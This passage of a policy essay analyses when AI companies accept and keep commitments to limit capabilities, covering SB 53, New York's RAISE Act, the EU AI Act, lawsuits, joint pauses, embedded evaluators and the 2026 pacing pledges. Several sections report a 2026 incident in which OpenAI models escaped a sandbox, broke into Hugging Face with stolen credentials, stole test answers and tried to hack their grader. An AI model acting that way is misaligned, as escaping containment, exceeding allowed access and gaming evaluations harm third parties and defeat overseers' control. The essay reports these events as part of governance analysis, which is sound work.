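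One objection is that Dickens wrote his list in 2025, when he already knew what AI had done. Someone writing in 2020 might have listed dozens of alarming possibilities, including some that turned out to be harmless, such as chatbots that strangers mistake for people. And "some degree" of agency is such a low bar that a promise based on it would have stopped a great deal of ordinary research. The objection is weaker for containment. In 2014 Bostrom was already discussing how a confined AI might escape, and the escape that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 was not a toy example. A fairer version of the exercise would use promises that companies wrote down beforehand, such as Anthropic's from 2023.

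### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

People who still want early promises can accept most of this and reply that promises can be made binding. The most direct way is a law that requires companies to follow their safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The law also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are complying.

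SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation. In the running example, the company needs another $48 billion of expected cost before it will keep its promise, which would take at least 48,000 violations. The law also lets the company decide what to promise. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. So it can avoid a fine by rewriting an inconvenient commitment before breaking it, as long as it explains the change. That explanation may be embarrassing, so SB 53 probably adds more to *R* than to *F*.

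SB 53's first year has also exposed some gaps. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that two months earlier, the law hadn't required OpenAI to tell the state that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. With few exceptions, developers have to report an incident only if it kills or injures someone or does catastrophic damage, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in losses.

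New York came closer to passing a limit. The version of its RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required annual independent audits and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But Hochul signed it on the condition that legislators would amend it. The amended version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, has no deployment ban or audit requirement, and its maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Even at $3 million per violation, the company in the example would have to commit about 16,000 violations before keeping its promise became cheaper than paying the fines.

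New York has one advantage over California. Its regulators can write further rules themselves, whereas California's law relies on recommendations to the legislature to update its definitions (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). Karnofsky warned in 2024 that every change to a law means a new political fight, so a regulator who can adjust the details may keep up better with AI.

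The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice, including its chapter on safety and security, agree to write and follow a safety framework. A percentage grows with the company, which partly answers Patell and Guest's worry about sums that come to look trivial. Even so, a company would need $1.6 trillion in turnover before 3% came to $48 billion. The Commission's power to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model may be a stronger deterrent, because the company would lose sales for as long as the order lasted.

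In December 2026, Congress had several bills on frontier AI before it but had passed none. President Trump had issued an executive order against burdensome state AI rules in December 2025, and in March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nevertheless finds an emerging consensus among the states that companies should adopt and publish safety frameworks. For now, a company deciding whether to break a promise has to allow for the chance that the law enforcing it will disappear, which lowers *s*.

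*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a sensible first step because the law produces evidence about the risks. The report argues that lawmakers who act too soon may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. It also says that California will need better ways to assess AI systems and a response to recursive self-improvement. If SB 53 leads to stronger laws, its effect will be greater than its $1 million fines suggest.

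### Suing over what a company said

States can use existing laws to sue an AI company that misleads the public about its safety. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured people that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant watch, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

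Florida sued OpenAI on June 1 under the state's law against deceptive practices, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If the state wins, it will be more expensive for a company to break its public statements about safety. How much more depends partly on what a court counts as one violation. At $10,000 each, it would take 4.8 million violations to reach $48 billion. That number seems implausible for a broken framework, but less so for a popular product if a court counts each misled customer separately.

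The states are also asking for remedies other than fines. California wants an injunction, a court order that a company can't satisfy simply by paying. Florida wants disgorgement, which would make OpenAI hand over profits it gained unlawfully. Neither suit is about a promise never to build a capability, but the same remedies would work well for enforcing one. If a court took back everything a company earned by breaking such a promise, the company would gain nothing by breaking it, however large *V* was.

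These laws punish companies for not doing what they say. The drawback is that a company can avoid punishment by promising less or using vaguer words, instead of behaving better. A company that expects to be sued over its promises will probably have its lawyers write them. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework, but they can still publish one that promises little.

### Contracts between rivals

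AI companies could also bind one another. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how this might work. If a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop training and deploying it, along with any similar models. The other companies would hear about the failure and pause similar work. All of them would resume only after someone had analyzed the danger and adequate safeguards were in place. Under a contract, an outside organization would run the tests, an independent arbitrator would settle disputes, and companies that broke the agreement would pay a penalty.

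A joint contract can add a penalty for breaking the promise and also make the promise cheaper to keep, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals that don't. Suppose $30 billion of the $50 billion in the example is sales that rivals would take. If all the companies pause together, *V* falls to $20 billion, and an extra $18 billion of expected cost is enough to make the company keep its promise. Rivals also have a strong interest in noticing if the company cheats.

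Alaga and Schuett were nonetheless skeptical that companies would sign. A company that did sign could still pay the penalty and carry on, since courts in many countries can't easily force a party to do what it agreed to do. A joint pause can also look very much like an agreement between competitors to hold back their products, which antitrust law exists partly to prevent. Alaga and Schuett left the legal question to specialists but suggested two ways around the problem. Each company could sign separately with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which could make a promise to pause a condition of membership. Or governments could grant an exemption, as they have done in other industries for matters of public importance.

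Alaga and Schuett preferred a version in which a single auditor tests every company's models and has the authority to start and end a pause. The tests would be more consistent, and the auditor would have enough access to see whether companies were complying. But companies could lose billions of dollars on the auditor's judgment, and Alaga and Schuett thought companies might accept this only if the tests were objective and their main competitors joined. If each company had a different auditor, a company that was falling behind might even hope to trigger a pause so it could catch up.

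### Making breaches visible

Outside verification increases *s*, the chance that a company has to pay a penalty, though it usually carries no penalty of its own. In the example, a $60 billion fine changes the company's decision only if the company sees more than an 80% chance of having to pay, so even an enormous fine may not deter it if monitoring is poor. Better monitoring also increases *R*, since customers and staff can't react to a breach they never hear about.

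Illinois is the first state to require this kind of check. Under a law signed on July 6, 2026, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they comply with the state's requirements for frameworks, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). They must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. This is better than letting companies judge themselves, but the developer still chooses its auditor, and AI can change a lot in the year between audits. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access, could notice a problem much sooner.

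A company may also need outside help to notice that it has broken a promise. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the July attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. A company can break a promise to contain its AI systems without anyone there deciding to, and no penalty will make it respond to a breach it hasn't noticed.

### Promises as first drafts

Karnofsky (2024) replies in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that critics expect the wrong thing of early promises. He compares if-then commitments to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of a damaged reactor core because they have a specific set of failures to study. AI companies have no such set, and he thinks they could take decades to reach that standard if they tried to do all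 the research first. Until then, he argues, the realistic alternative to rough commitments is probably almost no commitments.

The companies presented their frameworks as provisional. OpenAI labeled its early version a beta and called its thresholds speculative, and Google DeepMind described its framework as exploratory. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, thought critics should worry less about missing rigor and more about whether companies revise their frameworks often and resolve open questions. He thought they were doing this too slowly in 2024.

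This is a good defense of vague wording and immature tests, which can improve with practice, but a less convincing answer to time inconsistency. A company learns the most about a threshold as its models approach it, which is also when the company has the most to gain from moving it, so outsiders will struggle to tell an honest correction from a retreat. Karnofsky's suggestions for regulators would help a little. One was to require companies to publish risk practices with certain features, such as outside audits, and let the companies decide the details. Illinois has now done roughly that, but its auditors will measure a company against its framework for that year. To catch a retreat, they would also have to compare that framework with the one the company wrote when the threshold still looked far away.

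## The case for waiting until the capability can be seen

Some people would rather wait to ask for limits until a capability can be seen. They argue that a limit written before then will probably restrict the wrong thing. They also expect companies to give up more once they can see that the capability might hurt them too.

### Aiming at something nobody has seen

The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission that studied motor traffic in the early 1900s worried most about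 the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. A limit negotiated then might have controlled the dust without addressing exhaust fumes.

Similarly, the incident-reporting rules in California's AI law didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, which happened within seven months of the law taking effect. The break-in was alarming mainly because of what similar agents might do once they were more capable, and the drafters hadn't included a category for that.

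Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related argument about research in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that slowing AI down had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models can teach researchers far more, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

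Amodei is probably right that a year of delay buys more safety research now than it would have in 2023. That is an argument against slowing down in 2023, but not against promising then to slow down later, as Anthropic did that September. Much of the preparation for a limit also doesn't depend on having a dangerous model to study. Passing laws, training inspectors and agreeing on how to measure capabilities all take years. Amodei himself, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

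The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines rules that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. OpenAI went into far more detail about overriding state laws than about how to measure capabilities, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing, although the rest of the proposal depended on those. Nobody had yet built most of what the system needed to work. If governments start building it only when a capability becomes visible, they will have to wait until it is ready before they can limit that capability.

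Collingridge himself advised making decisions that are easy to reverse and looking hard for mistakes. For AI, that could mean asking companies early for tests, access and inspectors, which help against many dangers, and waiting to set a limit until somebody knows where it should be. The drawback is that agreeing to inspectors doesn't commit a company to stop if they find a problem.

### When the company could get hurt too

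The cost model has so far left out any harm that the capability might do to the company. Let *H* be the harm that the company expects to suffer if it goes ahead and would avoid by keeping the limit. It could include lawsuits, customers who leave, a government order to shut down, or an AI system that the company can no longer control. A company that cares only about money now agrees to a limit when

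B > p × q × (V − H)

If *H* is zero, this is the same condition as before. If *H* is larger than *V*, the company is better off with the limit, so it will sign even if it gets no credit for signing.

The table uses the earlier figures, with goodwill (*B*) of $0.2 billion and a company that is certain to keep its word (*q* = 1). The values of *H* are invented.

| Situation | *p* | *V* | *H* | Expected net cost | Does the company agree? |
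|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability looks remote | 0.1% | $50bn | $0 | $0.05bn | Yes |
| Capability looks near and mostly safe | 50% | $50bn | $5bn | $22.5bn | No |
| Capability is here and clearly dangerous | 100% | $50bn | $30bn | $20bn | No |
| The same, with rivals under the same limit | 100% | $20bn | $30bn | −$10bn | Yes |
| Capability is here and could ruin the company | 100% | $50bn | $60bn | −$10bn | Yes |

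The company is willing at first, becomes very unwilling as the capability gets closer, and may become willing again once it sees the danger. On this account the acceptance window can open twice. The two openings aren't equally good, because *H* also affects whether the company keeps its promise. It will now do so when

R + s × F + H > V

If breaking the agreement would cost the company $2 billion in damage to its reputation and carry no legal penalty, the company keeps its word if *H* is above $48 billion. A company that signs out of fear therefore has a reason to comply even without a court to enforce the agreement, but one that signed years earlier because the capability seemed remote gets that reason only if the danger appears in time.

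The order in the table seems more likely than the reverse, because companies usually learn what customers will pay for a product before they learn what damage it can do. But if a capability's dangers became clear before anyone could make money from it, *H* would rise ahead of *V* and the company might never refuse, so the dip in the middle isn't inevitable.

*H* also covers only what the company itself would suffer. If its AI did $300 billion of damage to other people, the company in this model would count only the losses that courts, regulators, customers and staff imposed on it. Liability law is one way to make the company bear the rest. Amodei argues that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, and that complying with AI laws should not protect them. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses this argument in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier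 Essay*.

The fourth row of the table shows why companies so often ask for everyone to be limited together. As in the example of a contract between rivals, a joint limit lowers *V* to $20 billion because competitors can't take the company's sales. It may also increase the harm the company avoids. If half of the $30 billion of harm would come from other companies' systems, holding back alone would spare the company only $15 billion. A company that asks for a joint limit but refuses to go first may be sincere, although an insincere one would do the same.

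A domestic law could provide most of this benefit without a treaty. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with regulation inside the United States may be good, although the group's longer plan begins with an international agreement. Such a law would bind the leading American companies at once, but each would still worry about losing business to China.

### The break-in and the employees' letter

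The break-in that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 involved two of its models, one newly released and the other a more capable research system. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the models found a previously unknown vulnerability that let them out of a closed test environment and onto the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to get into Hugging Face's production systems, where they stole the answers to the test OpenAI was giving them. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the research system and restricted its researchers' access to it.

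Amodei conceded in September that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the agents' behavior worried him. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also thought every leading AI company should act as if the incident had happened to it. In the model's terms, he was asking his rivals to raise their estimates of *H* without waiting for accidents of their own.

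Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, it supports the view that companies respond to danger only when they can see it.

A week after the disclosure, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published their open letter. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not call for a slowdown or ask any company to change what it was doing. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. OpenAI endorsed the letter, but it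 too expected the need to pace AI to come "at some point in the future".

A count made that evening, reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, based on workforce sizes from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. They included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Elon Musk's AI company was the notable absence.

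Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, went through the letter clause by clause. He was glad it existed and liked its frankness about automated research, but thought it badly understated the problem. He wrote that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean models that escape from test environments, while signatories might mean the end of humanity. He saw little use in "security measures" against machines that were rapidly improving themselves. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

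Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence but supported the decision not to use it, because many people would not have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it. He thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, since it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the risks were or whether the time to act had come. If-then commitments appealed to believers and doubters in much the same way in 2023. The ambiguity also makes the letter poor evidence of what any signatory would give up. Signing it did not commit OpenAI or Anthropic to any sacrifice, and if the government built the tools, either company could still oppose using them.

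### Four companies and an accord

The companies' leaders went further on Saturday, September 12. Berkowitz (2026) gives the times in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. About an hour later Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, followed at 7 p.m., saying the details needed work but the direction was correct.

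In his essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The essay also contained something close to a competitor clause for countries. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead and create a serious national security risk.

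None of the four leaders named a capability that his company would hold back, but they had publicly accepted that safety would require sacrifices. Altman said that the shift would have drawbacks and be worth it, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), and he announced that OpenAI would not go public that year. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. The pause is better evidence for the second opening of the window than any of the statements, because OpenAI gave up working time on its best models immediately after seeing one of them misbehave.

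David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, responded to the statements late that Saturday by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means companies getting rules written for their own benefit, such as rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. That is a reasonable suspicion about any company that asks for its own industry to be regulated. But refusing the dare wouldn't prove it, because a company in the third row of the table would want a joint limit and still refuse to limit itself alone.

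On September 29 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord sets out four layers of control over frontier models (the most capable ones). A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It should have an internal team check whether this monitoring works, and hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check too. An independent committee of its board should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

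The accord puts no capability off limits. The closest it comes is a line in the first layer saying that companies should ensure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. This line covers only how a model behaves, so a company can follow it while making the model as good at hacking as it likes. The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the accord's text allows that laws might eventually make sense. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

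### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators appear in both of Amodei's pacing essays and were the first part of the program that Anthropic adopted. Amodei describes them as outsiders, such as METR staff, who check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help judge its models' alignment. They examine how the company trains a model as well as the finished product.

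An evaluator of this kind doesn't limit any capability. Amodei argues for starting with one because nobody can otherwise verify a promise to slow down. Like other outside checks, evaluators increase *s* in the cost model. They may also affect *H*, because a company with outsiders on site is likely to learn sooner what its models are doing and to find it harder to ignore.

Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that banks accept those supervisors only because the government requires it under threat of heavy fines. He thought Anthropic's version would look more like Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the energy company's fraud. One reason was pay, since he kept seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued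 that an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth as much, would eventually apply for one of those jobs. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, he argued, the money would have to come from people who are deeply invested in Anthropic.

Karpf also cited the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's October assessment partly supports this, since Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence. An evaluator can still embarrass a company that has the power to dismiss it, which adds to *R*. Only a law could take away that power, and Amodei called for such a law in his November essay.

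### The first limits

On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans for slowing down. Getting every leading developer to agree on one plan may be hard. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* warned of this when it described three industry proposals that Altman had presented to OpenAI's employees.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that stopping or pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies had to slow down. He proposed five principles for a law, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes:

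- Companies at or near the frontier would assess the risks of a model whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block both a release and internal training.
- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
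- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei distinguishes the ordinary use of AI in research, which companies have relied on for years, from what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. He thinks no company should do the latter. Since there are many stages in between, he wants a rule that prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its replacement. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could make it much longer.

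Anthropic has volunteered to wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work, and the rule does not stop them from using older models for capabilities research.

The company also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It also pushed back the full internal use of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Dozens of technical staff had already moved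 from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following. Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called the measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Parekh also reports Amodei's point that six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

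Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposed that humanity was six generations of Claude away from AI that Anthropic could no longer stop. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted by itself would then add 84 days in total, and the legal minimum that Amodei proposed would add 360 to 540. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The legal minimum might therefore give about as much time as he thinks would help, but Anthropic's own wait would give much less. Both figures are generous because they assume that all progress stops during the wait.

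Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* later the same day. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence can be relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They backed perplexity as the measure, following Pachocki. They also wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of its future, and that every leading company should be willing to say the same. As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to one that didn't.

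| Date in 2026 | Step | Does it limit a capability? |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Employees' letter | No. It requests tools for slowing down later |
| September 12 | Statements by leaders of four companies | No. They support pacing in principle |
| September 12 | Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators | No. It adds oversight |
| September | OpenAI's pause in training and testing its most capable models | Yes, temporarily |
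| September 29 | White House accord | No. It adds oversight |
| November 30 | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes, but it covers only one use of a new model |
| November 30 | Anthropic's training delay and release pause | Yes, until Anthropic is satisfied with its safeguards |
| November 30 | Anthropic's staff moves and security fixes | No. They strengthen safeguards |
| November 30 | Amodei's principles for a law | Three of the five could, if Congress adopted them |
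| November 30 | OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | They would, but they have no number and no enforcer |

Companies agreed to oversight sooner and more widely than to limits. The limits they adopted were short or easy to reverse, and each company applied them only to itself. The more demanding limits all depended on a law or on rivals joining in, which is roughly what the model predicts for a company that now takes the danger seriously but would lose most of its sales if it stopped alone. Anthropic's history also fits the dip. It promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind, dropped that promise earlier in 2026, and accepted new restraints in November. But this is only one company, and a two-week wait is a much smaller commitment than the promise it dropped.

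### Afraid of AI, or of Congress?

Political pressure, as well as seeing the danger, could have changed the companies' minds. On September 12 the midterm elections were less than two months away. Berkowitz reports that legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to stay in session and do something about AI, and that Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced systems illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The companies had also seen the government intervene. During the summer Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another, according to Nolan.

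A forced shutdown harms the company, so it belongs in *H*, and the model treats a company that fears its own AI the same as one that fears Congress. But the source of the fear affects what limits the company will offer. A company worried about its AI has a reason to accept limits that really restrain it, while one worried about Congress needs only enough to satisfy legislators, and evaluators and board committees may do that with less sacrifice by the company.

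Karpf offers a further explanation for Anthropic in particular. He believes that Amodei means what he says, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and that its proposals would all benefit the company. Anthropic wants the government to require every company to do the testing that Anthropic already does. A leading company may also lose little from a rule that slows everyone equally, since it keeps its lead. Karpf added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking his company public. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and The Straits Times sees investor pressure behind the gap between the 14 days the company adopted and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends. This is the half of Collingridge's dilemma in which change has become expensive, because a great many people had a financial stake in the technology by the time the danger was plain enough to discuss.

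People who would wait for visible danger are also counting on it to appear in a mild form first, as it did in 2026. The break-in was alarming but did little damage, and OpenAI would have struggled to keep it quiet because the victim had noticed the attack and already reported it to law enforcement. If the model had hidden its behavior better, or the first accident had been much larger, companies would have had no such chance to reconsider. They were slow even with this warning. By Amodei's shorter estimate, a swarm capable of taking over the internet could exist six months after his September essay. Anthropic announced its 14-day wait 79 days into that period, when more than two-fifths of it had passed.

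## Does doubt make a company more willing or less?

The argument for asking early assumes that a company will readily promise to limit a capability it thinks unlikely, but the company might dismiss the request as baseless. A commenter on the online post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* wrote that people dislike calling for action on hypotheticals they see as unlikely, and that this makes coordination harder.

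The cost model can accommodate this reluctance. Let *C* be what a company loses simply by signing, for instance because its signature lends weight to a fear that it has been telling legislators to ignore. It now agrees when

B − C > p × q × V

With the earlier figures, a company that puts the chance of the capability at 0.1% gains $200 million in goodwill by signing and expects to give up $50 million. If signing also brings it more than $150 million of unwanted regulation, it refuses. More doubt barely helps, because even a company certain that the capability will never arrive refuses once *C* passes $200 million.

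The effect also depends on what the company doubts. It may think the capability won't arrive, or that it will arrive and do no harm. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, imagines two countries that could race to build superintelligence. In his example, humanity faces a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and perhaps 10% if both hold back. If the rival is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and winning may not be worth that. But a country that thinks the risk is imaginary sees only the benefits of winning, so it may race whatever the rival does and may not even want an agreement under which both slow down.

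A country that thought superintelligence impossible would expect neither danger nor benefit from it, so it could sign an agreement to limit it without expecting to lose anything. The argument for asking early therefore applies to companies that doubt a capability will arrive, but not to those that expect it and doubt only that it is dangerous.

### Which companies promised first

If doubt made companies more willing, the skeptics might have been among the first to publish safety frameworks. The table compares five companies.

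| Company | What its leaders had said | First framework | Did it promise to stop development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei (July 2023): AI could help many more people carry out large biological attacks within two to three years | September 19, 2023 | Yes, if safeguards fell behind |
| OpenAI | Altman signed a statement on extinction risk in May 2023 | December 18, 2023 | Yes, for models still rated "critical" after safeguards |
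| Google DeepMind | Hassabis signed the same statement | May 17, 2024 | Only as one of two options |
| Meta | Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist (June 2023): fear of an AI takeover is "preposterously ridiculous" | February 3, 2025 | Yes, if it could not reduce a "critical" risk |
| xAI | Musk (March 2024): perhaps a 10% to 20% chance that AI ends humanity | February 10, 2025 (draft) | Not in the version of August 2025 |

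The extinction statement was a single sentence calling the risk a global priority. Amodei signed it too, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, so the three companies whose heads signed it were the first three to publish frameworks. If the five companies had published in random order, there would have been a one in ten chance of this, so it may be luck. Musk doesn't fit the pattern, because he had signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and his company still published last. However, xAI was also the youngest of the five.

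The order of publication still counts against the simplest version of the premise, in which doubters volunteer because they expect the promise never to constrain them. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had some of the most capable models, and so the most reason to expect to need a framework soon. Meta and xAI published theirs just before or at the opening of a summit in France that they had agreed to treat as a deadline, so we can infer little from the dates about what either would have done if nobody had asked.

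Meta, the company with the most outspoken skeptic, made a blunter promise than Google DeepMind, as one would expect if the argument for asking early is right. Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company couldn't mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provided that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

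Meta's trigger was hard to reach, though, because a model had to "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe. A model that only matched what other tools could do might not count. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve frameworks, shows that Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not automated AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered all of these areas.

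Even the early adopters thought that the worst capabilities had not arrived. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's policy in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* and described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models". The company expected to have its framework running well before they materialized. OpenAI's policy (2023) went further, with a critical level that included a model that could do AI research fully autonomously, which OpenAI warned could set off an intelligence explosion. These companies took the danger seriously and thought they still had time, which is different from thinking the capability would never come.

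Amodei's position in 2023 was closer to uncertainty than to doubt. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said that rapid general progress was predictable but that it was very hard to predict when particular abilities would arrive. An if-then commitment suits someone who believes that. It is less useful to someone who is confident the capability won't arrive, and someone who is sure it will arrive next month needs the safeguards immediately.

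Anthropic's first policy made a firmer promise about the nearer danger. Anthropic promised specific safeguards for level 3, which it thought the next generation of models might reach, but only a definition for the more speculative level 4, perhaps because it knew enough about level 3 to be specific. xAI did the reverse in its draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which applied only to "future models not currently in development" and so exempted the models xAI was already building. xAI promised an update within three months, but its revised framework (2025) is dated August 20, more than three months after that deadline.

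### Sixteen signatures at Seoul

On May 21, 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the same promises. All five companies in the table signed, so this is a better test of what skeptical companies do when asked.

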